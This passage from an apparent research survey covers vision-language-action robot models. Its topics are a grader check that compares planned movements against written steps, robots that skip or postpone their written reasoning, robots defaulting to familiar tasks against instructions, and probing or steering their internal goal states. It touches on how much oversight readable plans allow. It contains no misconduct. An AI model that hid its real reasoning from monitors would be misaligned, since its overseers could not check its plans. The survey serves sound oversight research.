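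Their model is a version of π0 that writes the whole plan, the steps already done and the step to do next. It receives its last text again each time it writes a new one, so the text serves as a record of progress that people can read. On familiar tasks, the plans were right every time, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. The run-time check works as follows:

1. The model writes its next step.
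2. It generates ten candidate series of movements for that step, each ending where it would next stop to write.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each candidate.
4. GPT-4o, a VLM, compares the first image of the attempt and the predicted final image with the written step, and answers yes or no.
5. The robot carries out the first candidate that gets a yes.

The checked model succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. Its success rate stayed above 91% with reworded instructions or new descriptions of objects. It fell to 45% when the camera position and background changed, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar steps, the model beat earlier methods by up to 15 points. Without the check, training on more varied data made the model more capable but its movements more varied, so a correct plan more often led to the wrong movement.

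All these experiments took place in simulation, where a copy of the simulated world could predict each outcome almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy, and errors in either would weaken the check. The method also can't help if all ten candidates are bad. Because GPT-4o compares the outcome with the written step, a mistaken step passes the check if the robot performs it well.

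This is close to the safeguard that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed for language agents, in which another model grades each plan, except that here the other model grades the movement against the plan. A person who reads the plan has better reason to expect the outcome it describes, even if the text didn't cause the movement, because the program has searched for a movement that produces that outcome.

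### Keeping the benefit without the text

Writing takes time, and a robot may have to react within a fraction of a second. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use written reasoning in training and skip it when the robot runs. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this by reversing the order, so that the model chooses its action first and explains it afterward:

$$p(a, r \mid o) = p(a \mid o) \times p(r \mid a, o)$$

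When the model outputs the action before the written reasoning, the reasoning can't influence that action. Li Auto's strongest driving model scored 73.49% at choosing a direction without written reasoning, 72.14% with the reasoning first and 74.50% with the action first. In a weaker model, writing the reasoning first raised the score from 63.73% to 68.89%.

These models differ in training as well as in order. One further model avoids that problem because it was trained on an equal mixture of both orders. With the same weights, it scored 71.71% when it wrote before acting and 74.04% when it acted before writing. Most of the differences are only one or two points, and they are even smaller for drawing paths.

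The result also held for a robot arm. Lin and colleagues trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-90, 90 simulated tasks, using annotated demonstrations from ECoT-Lite, a 2025 project by William Chen and colleagues on more efficient training for embodied reasoning. The model succeeded 67.1% of the time when it wrote its reasoning before the action and 69.2% when it produced the action first. OpenVLA without written reasoning had reached 62.0%, though that figure comes from another team's work. Training on the written reasoning apparently improved the network's internal processing, and the benefit remained when the network produced its action before any text.

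In *Thinking VLA*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model on π0.5's architecture. It writes its next subgoal, generates a picture of the scene it should reach, and then describes in words how to get there. During training, they randomly removed each of the two written parts, a method called *reasoning dropout*. The model therefore learned to produce movements with or without these parts, and a developer can skip the text when speed matters more than quality.

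*Coarse-to-Control* (2026) describes a VLA that plans in action tokens instead of text. Each step of its plan adds up a series of small movements and records the gripper's final position. For example, ten movements of half a centimeter forward become one planned movement of five centimeters. The model then generates the detailed movements with this rough route as part of its input. On LIBERO, the success rate rose from 96.45% without a plan to 97.90% with one that covered 160 future movements. The gain is small, but there was little room for improvement. A program can convert the plan into a path and display it, so people can see where the arm is about to go but not what the robot is trying to achieve.

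Other developers replace the text with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several such models from the same year, including Fast-ThinkAct, Latent Reasoning VLA and LaST₀. Fast-ThinkAct's developers describe its hidden plans as "verbalizable", meaning they can be put into words. Those words would need the same tests as any other written reasoning, because a fluent translation of a hidden plan can still be wrong or omit whatever determined the movement.

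If a model keeps the benefit of reasoning without writing readable text, the ability to work out the next step has moved into its weights. This is general competence and doesn't suggest that the robot has a persistent goal. But it weakens the argument that people can inspect such a robot's plans, because the robot can choose a movement without writing anything down, and an explanation that comes after the movement is too late to prevent a mistake.

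Text can help to predict a movement without causing it, as when the two unconnected parts of the network agreed about the mug 98% of the time. That agreement depends on the scene having one clear answer. In an unfamiliar scene, the text and the movement may not match, and correcting the text would then not stop the robot.

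## Whether the instruction or the familiar scene decides what the robot does

An instruction is an input to the network, like a camera image, so researchers can measure its effect by changing it and watching what the robot does differently. A robot that puts a bowl on a plate when asked may have followed the request, or it may have done what demonstrators always did in that scene. Success on familiar tasks can't separate these explanations, so experimenters change one thing at a time:

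- *They hide the instruction.* If the robot still completes the task after a null prompt, it didn't need the words.
- *They ask for something else that is feasible in the same scene.* If the robot carries out the old task anyway, the scene prevailed over the words.
- *They move the objects and keep the instruction.* The familiar movement now leads to the wrong place, so the robot has to connect the words with what its cameras show.

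Rewording a request or changing the tablecloth is a much weaker test. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the old movement still works after such a change, so a robot can pass by repeating it.

### Why a policy can do without the words

Suppose a data set contains only two instructions, "open the drawer" and "pick up the can". The table gives made-up shares of the demonstrations in four scenes. The last column assumes that the robot has perfect motor skill and that the test has the same mix of tasks as the training data.

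| Scene | "Open the drawer" | "Pick up the can" | Best score without reading the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Can only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Drawer and can, evenly mixed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Drawer and can, mostly drawer | 95% | 5% | 95% |

A policy that can't read does best by performing each scene's most common task. If every scene has one task, this gives a perfect score. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to show what the instruction *i* adds to the scene *s* in predicting the action *a*:

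$$p(a \mid s, i) = p(a \mid s) \times \frac{p(i \mid a, s)}{p(i \mid s)}$$

In the first row, both parts of the fraction are 1, so the instruction adds nothing. In the evenly mixed scene, the chance that the demonstrator opens the drawer is 0.5 before anyone reads the instruction. The fraction for "open the drawer" is 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the chance to 1.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures this property of a data set as *scene entropy*, the average uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. It is 0 bits for each of the first two rows, 1 bit for the even mix and about 0.29 bits for the lopsided one. The four main LIBERO task sets together have 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. The paper's own benchmark, with 75 tasks in six kinds of scene, has 3.78 bits.

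### Hiding the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without any instructions and compared it with an ordinary version. Over 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, the model trained without them succeeded 44.6% of the time and the ordinary one 47.8%. Their success rates were also similar on LIBERO, except on LIBERO-Goal.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took VLAs trained with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. The table shows the success rate without the instruction, followed by the rate with it in parentheses.

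| LIBERO task set | Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% (97.8%) | 83.2% (97.6%) | 28.0% (96.8%) | 68.2% (98.8%) |
| Object | 99.6% (98.8%) | 98.2% (98.4%) | 26.8% (98.8%) | 56.6% (98.2%) |
| Long | 86.0% (92.0%) | 85.0% (94.5%) | 15.6% (85.2%) | 71.6% (92.4%) |
| Goal | 9.8% (97.4%) | 10.0% (97.9%) | 3.4% (95.8%) | 10.2% (98.0%) |

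With ten equally common tasks in one scene, a policy that doesn't use the instruction should succeed at most about 10% of the time, and three of the four models score almost exactly that. The high normal scores on LIBERO-Goal also show that all of these models use the instruction when the training data require it.

The first column shows that a network can learn these tasks without instructions, but it doesn't show that an ordinary VLA ignores its instructions. The other columns are better evidence of a default behavior learned in training. However, an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which may disrupt the network and could explain part of π0's low scores.

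Lian and colleagues also trained on two large collections of real robot recordings. The version without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, fairly close to the ordinary version's 0.08, but it almost never succeeded on SimplerEnv, where the ordinary version succeeded 55.2% of the time. They take this as a sign that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings. It also suggests that the ordinary version learned something useful from the instructions, even though the difference in loss was small.

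### Asking for a different task

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from LIBERO's scenes. In each of its 50 tasks, the robot is told to do something feasible that it rarely or never practiced in that scene, such as picking up an object that used to be part of the background. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot finished the requested task, and how often it instead attempted the scene's familiar task.

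| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the old task's object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

An inability to grasp the new object wouldn't explain why a robot given such a task so often completes the old one. To see how much the old object mattered, Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes and repeated the same requests. Averaged over the three models, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots already had some of the necessary skill, but the familiar object had been diverting them from the requested one.

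Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found much the same in *LIBERO-Plus* with a simpler swap. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped nearly to zero and the robots tended to pick up the soup. The study mainly tested robustness to seven kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting and the arm's starting position. A new camera angle lowered π0's success from 94.2% to 15.8%, and a new starting position lowered it to 6.6%. Rewording the instruction lowered success less than most other changes did, which Fei and colleagues attribute to the models ignoring the instruction altogether.

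That is too strong in general, given the LIBERO-Goal scores above. Fei and colleagues report that hiding the instruction hurt OpenVLA-OFT mainly on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. The robustness scores are also out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the whole LIBERO-Plus benchmark for a newer policy that also models how the scene will change. That is 2.1 points above π0.5, which puts π0.5 at 85.7%. But π0.5 is one of the models that usually performed the old task in LIBERO-CF, so a robot can become much more robust to lighting and camera angles without becoming much better at doing something new on request.

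### When a word brings back an old movement

A robot can respond strongly to an instruction and still do the wrong thing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task with a red object and a blue object, one above the other. In training, requests for the red object were paired with a downward movement. The experimenters then put the red object on top.

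NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 grasped the correct object only 5% of the time, whether the request named red or blue. A network that ignored the words and always went to the same place would have been right for one of the two colors, averaging 50%. GR00T N1.6 did far worse because "red" sent the arm down and "blue" sent it up, although it followed "top" and "bottom" perfectly.

Two other VLAs behaved differently on the same task. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object, so it was right 100% of the time for "top" and 30% for "bottom". π0.5 scored closer to chance and often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the word and the image had opposing effects on the arm's movement and canceled out, but they didn't test this directly.

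The same study found that the models tended to follow the order of steps they had seen in training. In a food-packing task, every training sequence began with a burger and continued with either fries or a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, the three models succeeded 5%, 15% and 0% of the time, typically because they reached for the burger first.

To study how robots fail, Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 requests or scenes that mostly called for a new action and labeled 381 attempts. The robot repeated the scene's original task in 52% of attempts and performed another task it had been trained on in 15%. Including a few attempts that mixed trained tasks, familiar behavior accounted for 69%. The robot followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27% of attempts, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%.

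The robot usually followed an object that had moved ten centimeters, so it wasn't blindly replaying coordinates. In nine attempts, the experimenters swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the object that had taken the requested object's place. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a familiar movement and vision then corrects its details.

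Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested the influence of the scene and the instruction separately in six VLAs. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position, and π0.5 reached the object in only 42 of 200 attempts. This result alone doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction was the cause, because both were associated with the old position.

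Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged and requested an object that had stood somewhere else in its own training demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA moved the arm to where the scene's usual task began, which the researchers call a *scene shortcut*. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved it to where the requested object had stood in training. In this *instruction shortcut*, the instruction does change where the arm goes, but the arm goes to a location learned in training instead of to the object in view.

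π0.5 had not lost track of the object. Inside the network, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. On one route, the parts of the network that process the image take in the instruction, and the action expert reads the result. On the other, the action expert reads the instruction directly.

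By a stricter count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. The direct route therefore helped very little on familiar tasks and did harm once the object had moved. Nothing in training pushed the model to drop it, because both routes led the robot to the same place in the demonstrations.

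### Training on scenes with several tasks

If the problem comes from scenes with only one task, the obvious remedy is to show the robot several tasks per scene. Collecting such demonstrations is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, added artificial alternatives to existing recordings:

1. A VLM looks at a moment in a recording and proposes something else the robot could have done, such as turning left toward a door when it actually turned right.
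2. The VLM also names the simple movement this would require, for example "turn left".
3. A separate policy, trained to carry out such simple commands, generates the movement.
4. The new instruction and movement join the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

People judged only about 70% of the alternative labels correct, but training on them still improved real-world navigation by 27%. For a robot arm, the new data made little difference when the scene contained only the requested object, but doubled the success rate when distracting objects were present. This is the pattern one would expect if the robot were making better use of the instruction.

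Chen and colleagues tried the complementary approach, in which the instruction stays the same and different scenes require different actions. On a real arm, a model trained this way succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with objects in unfamiliar positions, compared with 3 for a model trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations. Adding more ordinary demonstrations helped much less. In simulation, even with the full original data set, the success rate was at least 34 percentage points lower on changed tasks than on familiar ones.

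The alternatives must also look different to the robot. In one early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction no longer determined the movement, and the robot apparently couldn't tell from the image whether the scene was mirrored.

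More precise instructions can help as well. *FineVLA* (2026) reports real-robot tests in nearly identical scenes where the instruction specifies details such as the color or pose of the object to pick up. Adding detailed descriptions of the demonstrations to the training data raised the score from 22 to 40 for color and from 24 to 47 for pose.

The best case for large, varied data sets comes from Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on data from many robots, homes and tasks, including failed attempts. During training, the network also received a label for the quality of each attempt and, in some examples, a picture of the scene the robot should produce next. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6 did.

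Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In that data, trash went into the bin, dishes went into a tub, and food went from the refrigerator to the microwave. When instructed to do the reverse in each case, π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier models. The company ran these tests itself, and π0.7 differs from the earlier models in too many ways for the tests to show which change mattered most. Still, the results are good evidence that the failures above aren't inherent in VLAs. Most of those failures occurred after developers had fine-tuned a model on a small set of tasks, whereas Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without such fine-tuning.

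Training on scenes with several tasks does not fully solve the problem, however. After fine-tuning on Guo and colleagues' data, π0.5 chose the right object or action 55.7% of the time on average, compared with only 12.3% with a null prompt, so it clearly used the words. But on requests involving relations such as "to the left of", its score fell from 99.1% in familiar layouts to 45.5% when the objects changed places. Guo and colleagues also tried a stronger VLM, extra training on questions about pictures, and Lian and colleagues' method, but none closed the gap.

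### Strengthening the instruction

Lian and colleagues' own remedy changes the training loss. They train the network to predict the movement both with and without the instruction, and reward internal states that carry information about the instruction beyond what the scene provides. This raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% and on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm and a block of an unfamiliar color, the robot succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, up from 2.

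Other methods intervene while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose positive numbers mean moving toward the old object and negative numbers mean moving toward the requested one. If the network produces 0.8 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, the instruction shifts the output by −0.3, which is too little to change the arm's direction. Setting ω = 3 triples that shift, giving 0.8 + 3 × (−0.3) = −0.1, so the arm moves toward the requested object. But a large ω can make movements inaccurate, so Fang and colleagues used 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the π models.

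When a separately trained network predicted the movement without the instruction, this method raised π0.5's rate of contact with the requested object on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT improved less and still completed only 2.1% of the requested tasks. On a real arm, average success rose by 17.2 percentage points.

Exaggerating the effect of the words doesn't help if the words themselves send the robot to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues found that with a version of this method, π0.5 reached for a displaced can of soup only 5 times out of 50, down from 21. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which stood where the soup used to be. Their alternative strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route. It raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% when objects in the LIBERO-Object tasks changed places, while success on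 the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, fine-tuned the general version of π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting bread on a plate. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot tends to reach for the bread even when asked for the apple. Their method, DeLock, penalizes changes to the image-processing weights during training. When the robot runs, DeLock also exaggerates the difference between the new instruction and the one used in training.

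DeLock put the apple or carrot on the plate in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 for an earlier method for preserving a model's abilities. Protecting the image-processing weights without the second step still produced 15 successes with the new objects. In the test of new locations, a robot trained to take the right-hand cup never took the left-hand one with this protection alone, but did so in 14 of 20 attempts once Huang and colleagues added the second step. The general model had evidently learned about apples and about left and right, and narrow fine-tuning had made what it had learned hard to use.

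### Why such a habit is not a standing aim

Many of these robots have trained defaults in a fairly strict sense, because they skillfully complete a recognizable task contrary to a clear instruction. Their behavior resembles the CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level, except that the robots received an instruction that should have determined which task they did.

A robot with a lasting goal would aim for the same outcome in different scenes. OpenVLA-OFT instead performs whichever task is associated with the scene in front of it, and the π models often go to where the named object used to be. A robot that picks up butter because soup used to be there isn't pursuing soup, and it shows no general tendency to seek butter either. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object, the robots followed the new instruction more often, whereas a robot that still had the old goal would have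 had a reason to look for the missing object.

The experiments weren't designed to find a standing aim and can't rule one out, because the tasks were short and nobody blocked the robot's usual route to a familiar outcome. A robot that defaults to a familiar action may also still have encoded the request. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that the requested target can often be recovered from a policy's internal states even when the robot goes for something else.

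## Where the goal is represented inside the network

To find out whether a goal recovered from a network's internal states controls the robot, researchers have to change those states and watch whether the robot's behavior changes too. Recovering the goal does not by itself show that it controls the robot.

### Probes, patches, steering and sparse autoencoders

While a VLA runs, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming movement. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these activations that researchers fit to predict something they already know, such as the height of the gripper:

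$$\hat{y} = w^{\top} x + b$$

Here *x* stands for the activations, and the researchers fit *w* and *b*. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes to four VLAs. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position but did less well on the movements the robot was about to make.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but the network may not use it. For example, while a robot wipes a kitchen counter, a probe might recover the time on a wall clock from the network's activations, even though the time doesn't affect how the robot wipes.

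*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Wulff and Cangelosi describe it as running the network on two inputs, copying the activations at one place from the first run into the second, and measuring how much some score *M* changes:

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{second run with copied activations}) - M(\text{second run})$$

If a robot told to fetch the red cup reaches for the blue one after researchers copy in activations from a "blue cup" run, those activations evidently affect its choice. But activations near the end of the network already contain a nearly finished movement, so copying them there will redirect the arm whether or not they represent a goal.

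*Steering* means adding a chosen list of numbers to the network's activations while the robot runs, for instance to make it move more slowly. It shows what effect a particular change inside the network has on behavior.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that helps people interpret the first. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that single activations rarely have a clear meaning because the network represents many quantities with overlapping sets of activations. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of "features" and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. If one feature is active whenever the gripper closes on a bowl, a researcher can name it, but the name is a guess until someone changes the feature and sees what the robot does.

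### Playing one task's activations into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang used all these tools in more than 420,000 attempts for *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (March 2026, later revised). They tested π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, a model with about 0.9 billion weights that can operate several kinds of robot. As a control, they included ACT, a small imitation policy that takes no instructions.

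Their main experiment on π0.5 went as follows:

1. They recorded the activations while the robot completed task A.
2. They put the robot in the scene for task B and gave it the instruction for task B.
3. At every step, they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert with the recording from task A.
4. They compared the direction of the resulting movement, $a$, with the robot's usual movements in the two tasks:

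$$\Delta = \cos(a, a^A) - \cos(a, a^B)$$

If Δ is positive, the robot's movement is more like its movement in task A. The main results exclude near-ties, where Δ is within 0.05 of zero, and this exclusion makes a large difference for some models.

| Model | Followed task A, without near-ties | Followed task A, with near-ties | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
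| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The injection stopped all five models from doing their assigned task, but only π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT clearly switched to the other task. The comparison should favor task A about half the time by chance, and with random activations of the same size, π0.5 followed task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes.

The models are hard to compare. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures with near-ties use the gripper's velocity instead of the model's output. In SmolVLA, the researchers could overwrite only part of each layer's output, which may explain some of its resistance. The ACT result is uninformative because the injection didn't change the model's output.

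Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they instructed the arm to do the toy task but injected activations from the stacking task, it stacked blocks in all 26 attempts. When they swapped the tasks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 attempts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. With random activations, the arm performed the task it was not instructed to do once in 48 attempts.

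The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its position during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper, sometimes on the wrong block and sometimes on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert holds "coordinate-bound" motor programs, meaning movements toward fixed places rather than objects. The injection is weaker evidence for this than it seems. After the last two layers, the network does little except convert the result into a movement. When the team also reused the random noise from the original run, π0.5's output matched the recorded movement exactly. The experiment is therefore close to replaying a recording, which would send any robot to the old position. Without the injection, the same arm reached for the object in its new place.

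A weaker injection lets the network respond more to the scene. In simulation, an even mixture of recorded and live activations still made π0.5 follow task A in 34 of 35 attempts. With one quarter recorded, it did so in only 4. But the best evidence for stored positions is still behavioral. In tests, an unmodified π0.5 often reached for where an object used to be.

### Restoring a goal without an instruction

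With a null prompt, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of attempts on LIBERO-Object and 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 91.0% and 92.6% with the correct instruction. Each figure covers 500 attempts, but the software started each of the ten tasks from one fixed layout, so the attempts varied less than one might expect from a sample of that size.

A probe identified, with more than 99% accuracy, which kind of prompt each model had received. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the instruction but use it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. That conclusion is too strong for π0.5, which lost almost 60 points on LIBERO-Object even though the scene there usually makes the goal clear.

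π0.5 also completed the task in 96.7% of attempts when the instruction told it *not* to. This was a test of only 30 attempts, and the success rate with the ordinary instruction was 86.7%, so the small difference between the two means nothing. Still, the word "not" evidently had little effect. Imitation training offers few examples of what a prohibition requires, so the written limits that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest for language agents would probably achieve nothing with a robot like this one.

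To find out where the goal enters the network, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then edited the VLM's activations at a single layer, either by copying in the activations that the true instruction had produced or by adding the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

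| Model | Filler only | True instruction | Filler with the best edit | Filler with a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 139/150 | 137/150 | 6/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 44/50 | 0/150 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 |

The edit restored the goal in four of the five models, all but OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate VLM and expert. In π0.5, adding the same direction at every word position in an early layer was enough for success in 113 of 150 attempts. An attempt at later layers had failed, so π0.5 apparently takes in the instruction in its early layers. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports a similar result for π0, which completed more than 80% of its tasks with a blank prompt once the researchers added the task's average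 text activations.

This is much better evidence about goals than the injection into the last layers, because the rest of the network still has to turn the edited state into a movement. But the edits came from runs of the same task in the same scene. They restored goals the robot could already pursue, and nobody tested whether the edits could override a conflicting instruction.

Grant and colleagues describe the VLM as selecting the goal and the expert as holding the coordinates, but the evidence only partly supports this division. In SmolVLA, probes recovered far more about the physical state of the scene from the expert than from the VLM. But in π0.5, a classifier identified the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from the VLM and up to 66.4% from the expert, so the expert also contains considerable information about the goal.

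In these models, the instruction creates a temporary goal state each time the network runs, which a generally competent model needs in order to follow different instructions. The edits didn't test whether the network also has a goal that persists between runs.

### Which layers respond to changed words

Wulff and Cangelosi examined the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's long tasks, they changed the instruction by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or removing the text. They then estimated how much each layer's response to the change affected the predicted movement.

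In GR00T N1.7, whose action module has 32 layers, changing the instruction had effects mainly in roughly the first ten. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the earliest of its 18 layers and in some later ones. Reversing directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects. Naming an absent object affected GR00T N1.7 about as much as using a synonym, which is unexpected if the network is supposed to search for the object named in the instruction.

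The results for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable than those for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients and avoids a separate run for every layer. When they checked a sample of layers with real patches, the correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 for π0.5. For π0.5 with reversed directions, the methods also disagreed on the sign of the effect.

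They also measured every prediction against the original demonstration and didn't let the robot act on the changed instructions. A large effect therefore shows that a word influences the movement, but not that the robot would follow the new instruction. This fits Grant and colleagues' results, because a word can change the expert's calculations without determining whether the task succeeds.

### Steering movements and choices

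Even after training on robot movements, a VLA keeps some connections between words and actions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in the language part whose output favors related words, such as words for slowness. They then fixed the activity of groups of these neurons while the robot ran. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% further on average when they fixed the "fast" neurons than when they fixed the "slow" ones.

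Researchers tested π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm. Activating the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and activating the "slow" neurons made the model's predicted movements smaller. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons made hardly any difference. The demonstrations varied in height and speed, but their instructions never mentioned either, so the model had probably learned what "low" and "slow" mean in earlier training. Adding those words to the instruction had less effect than activating the neurons.

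Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 with their linear probes. If the probe predicts $\hat{y}$ and the researchers want $y^*$, the smallest change to the activations that produces this prediction is

$$u = (y^* - \hat{y})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, *w* is (3, 4), the probe predicts a lift of 0.05 meters and the target is 0.10. Then *u* = 0.05 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.006, 0.008), which raises the prediction by 3 × 0.006 + 4 × 0.008 = 0.05. This guarantees only that the probe's prediction changes, so the team ran the robot to test whether the arm also lifts the object higher.

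They also applied the method to choices between objects and between ways of grasping, with 50 attempts per condition on a real arm:

| Preferred behavior | Unmodified π0.5 | With a changed prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana for a blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl for an oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

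Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the probes on 50 ordinary attempts to predict which object or grasp the robot would choose. The method therefore controls one known choice and doesn't give the robot a general idea of safety, and they say that it doesn't guarantee safety. The object tests measured only whether the robot picked up the right item, not whether it finished the task. Still, changing the prompt made the blender choice slightly worse, while a small change to the activations worked every time.

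### Evidence of planning ahead

Researchers have found better evidence of internal planning in networks that play games. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a study that detected the best moves up to three turns ahead in the internal states of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Another study found states that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve a level of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for planning in such a network: it should represent consequences several steps ahead, refine its plan as it computes, and revise the plan when a route is blocked or inferior.

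The evidence from VLAs is much weaker. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, summarized each camera image as a list of numbers, $e_t$, and calculated how it would change over the next *K* steps:

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

Molinari and colleagues used probes to predict the change over 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. Probes on OpenVLA's activations did better than probes that received only the network's initial representation of its input. They take this as evidence of an internal world model, meaning knowledge of how the scene will develop.

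The probe results have a simpler explanation than planning. Much of what changes in these scenes is the robot's own arm, so a network that has computed its next movement already has information about what comes next. To predict 30 steps ahead, it may be enough to have learned how a familiar task usually goes. A planner would also have to compare the results of different movements, and the probes don't test whether the network does this. Molinari and colleagues didn't change the predicted future to see whether the robot would act differently.

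Language models may plan a little. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B predicted short sequences of its upcoming moves better than chance. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations revealed more about the next move and less about the longer route. A VLA might inherit a similar ability from its VLM, or might lose it during action training.

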